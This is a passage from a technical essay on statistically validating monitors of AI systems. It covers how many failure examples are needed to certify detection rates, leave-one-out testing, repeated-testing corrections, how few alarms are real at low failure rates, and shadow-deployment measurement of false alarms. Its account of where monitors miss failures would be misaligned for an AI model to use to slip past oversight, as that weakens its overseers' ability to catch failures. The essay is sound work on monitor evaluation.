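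The formula for false alarms also gives the number of failure examples needed to test the detection rate when the monitor catches them all. Showing a detection rate above 90% takes 29 examples, and showing one above 99% takes 299. Even a good monitor would usually not pass such a test, because one that catches 90% of failures has only a 5% chance of catching all 29. A test that allows some misses needs more examples. If the true detection rate is 90%, a developer needs about 85 examples for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 80%.

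The table shows the effect of dividing ten failures between training and testing, for a probe with 100 effective dimensions and a signal size of 4. Detection rates are for a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Training failures | Test failures | True detection rate | Chance of catching all test failures | What catching them all would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79% | – | nothing |
| 8 | 2 | 75% | 56% | above 22% |
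| 5 | 5 | 63% | 10% | above 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 36% | 0.03% | above 69% |

No division gives both a good probe and a convincing test. *Leave-one-out* testing does better because it uses each failure for both. The developer trains ten probes, each on nine of the failures, and tests each probe on the failure it didn't see. Each probe needs its own threshold, but setting it takes only normal examples. In this example, a probe trained on nine failures would catch 77%, close to the final probe's 79%. Any two of the ten probes share eight training failures, so their results aren't fully independent and the confidence limits above are only approximate. If several failures come from one incident, the developer should leave them all out together, or the test will mainly measure whether the probe recognises that incident.

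*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* describes a procedure that accepts a threshold only if the counts of missed failures and false alarms both pass an exact statistical test. If no threshold passes, the procedure sets none. A developer with ten failures to test on who required a 90% detection rate at 95% confidence would never get a threshold, because even detecting all ten would not be enough to pass.

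### Testing more than once

Failures arrive one at a time, so a developer may test the monitor after each new one and stop when the result looks good. Ordinary confidence limits don't account for this repeated testing. In *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, Foo and Chang (2026) studied the same problem in medical models that predict rare outcomes. They simulated 40 patient profiles whose true risk lay exactly on the threshold for referral, so any confident verdict that a profile's risk was above or below it would be unjustified. With ordinary 95% limits, at least one profile received such a verdict in 18.9% of simulations after one check of the data, and in 76.2% after 20 checks.

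Their correction divides the permitted error among all the planned looks and profiles. It roughly doubled the width of the limits and brought the error rate below 1%. For a monitor, the same correction adds little burden for normal examples but more for failures. With ten planned looks, certifying a 1% false-alarm rate takes 528 normal examples at each look instead of 299. Catching ten failures out of ten then shows only that the detection rate is above 59%, instead of above 74%.

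Trying many probes on the same few failures has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 probes on the same ten failures, each probe catches half of all failures in the long run, and their errors are independent. About two times in three, the best probe will catch at least eight of the ten. The developer would need new failures to find out that this probe is no better than the others.

Foo and Chang also applied their method to records of 300,000 births in the United States. Of these infants, 1,660 died within a year. The model used 12 facts known at birth. On births from the following year, it had an AUROC of 0.854 and its predicted risks were accurate on average. But the method did not certify the model's decisions at a 5% risk threshold in any of 1,000 different orderings of the records. Even with data from all 1,660 deaths, the decision was uncertain for 41% of the babies who might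 have needed referral.

A simpler rule, applied to all babies together, was met after about 141,000 births and 808 deaths, even though 57% of the possible referrals were still unresolved. Most babies were so clearly at low risk that the overall result obscured the uncertainty about the rest. Similarly, a monitor can be right on almost all runs because almost all runs are normal.

These requirements are much stricter than those for a single detection rate, because Foo and Chang wanted a reliable decision for nearly every kind of patient who might be referred. A developer who needs only an overall detection rate needs far fewer than 1,660 failures. But precision depends on the number of real events in both cases. Foo and Chang show that synthetic examples generated from the observed data contain no new information about the true risk, so generating 100 variants of ten test failures doesn't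 give a developer the precision of 100 real failures.

### How many alarms are real

A low false-alarm rate can still mean that nearly every alarm is false. Suppose 1 in 10,000 runs fails, and a monitor catches 90% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate. A million runs contain 100 failures, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 112 is real. For a failure rate p, a detection rate R and a false-alarm rate α, the share of alarms that are real is

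pR / (pR + (1 − p)α).

Raising the threshold increases this share but makes the monitor miss more failures. In the two-cloud model, a monitor that catches 90% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate has a separation of about 3.6. The table shows how this monitor performs at stricter thresholds.

| False-alarm rate | Failures caught per million runs | False alarms per million runs | Share of alarms that are real | Normal examples to certify the rate |
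|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 46 | 100 | 31% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 26 | 10 | 72% | 300,000 |

Real scores often have more extreme values than a bell curve, in which case the lower rows would be worse.

Whether it is acceptable for only 1 in 112 alarms to be real depends on what an alarm does. It would be intolerable if each alarm blocked the user. If alarms instead send runs to a person for review, that person finds one failure per 112 runs rather than one per 10,000. A second automatic check could do most of this reviewing. If it also caught 90% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones would remain per million runs. The share of real alarms would improve much less if both checks made the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues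 compared scores on attempted attacks and found that their probe agreed less with a separate language-model classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other. Pairing a probe with a classifier is therefore promising.

### False alarms on real traffic

Developers of deployed monitors can put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate using ordinary traffic, without labelling it. If failures are very rare, almost all traffic is normal, so the false-alarm rate can hardly be higher than the share of traffic flagged. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a *shadow deployment*, in which a system scores real conversations without acting on the result. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. The false-alarm rate was therefore at most about 0.05%,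 or 500 in a million. Somebody has to read a sample of the flagged traffic to find out how many of the flags were real.

Real traffic is worth measuring because a threshold set on other data won't flag exactly the same share of it. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The same systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic. These lower rates favoured the developer, but the difference in Gao's AgentDojo test was unfavourable.

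A false-alarm rate averaged over all traffic can also hide higher rates for particular users. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their language-model classifiers did. Kramár and colleagues therefore measured false alarms separately for different kinds of harmless prompt. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, 1.2% of very long ones, 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of longer conversations on that subject. To make the test harder, they used ordinary prompts from general conversations to choose the threshold and ordinary prompts from coding in the final test.

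Developers can learn much less from traffic about missed failures. In the example with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor misses ten failures per million runs, and these are scattered among about 990,000 runs that triggered no alarm. Someone reading those runs at random would have to read about 99,000, on average, to find each missed failure.
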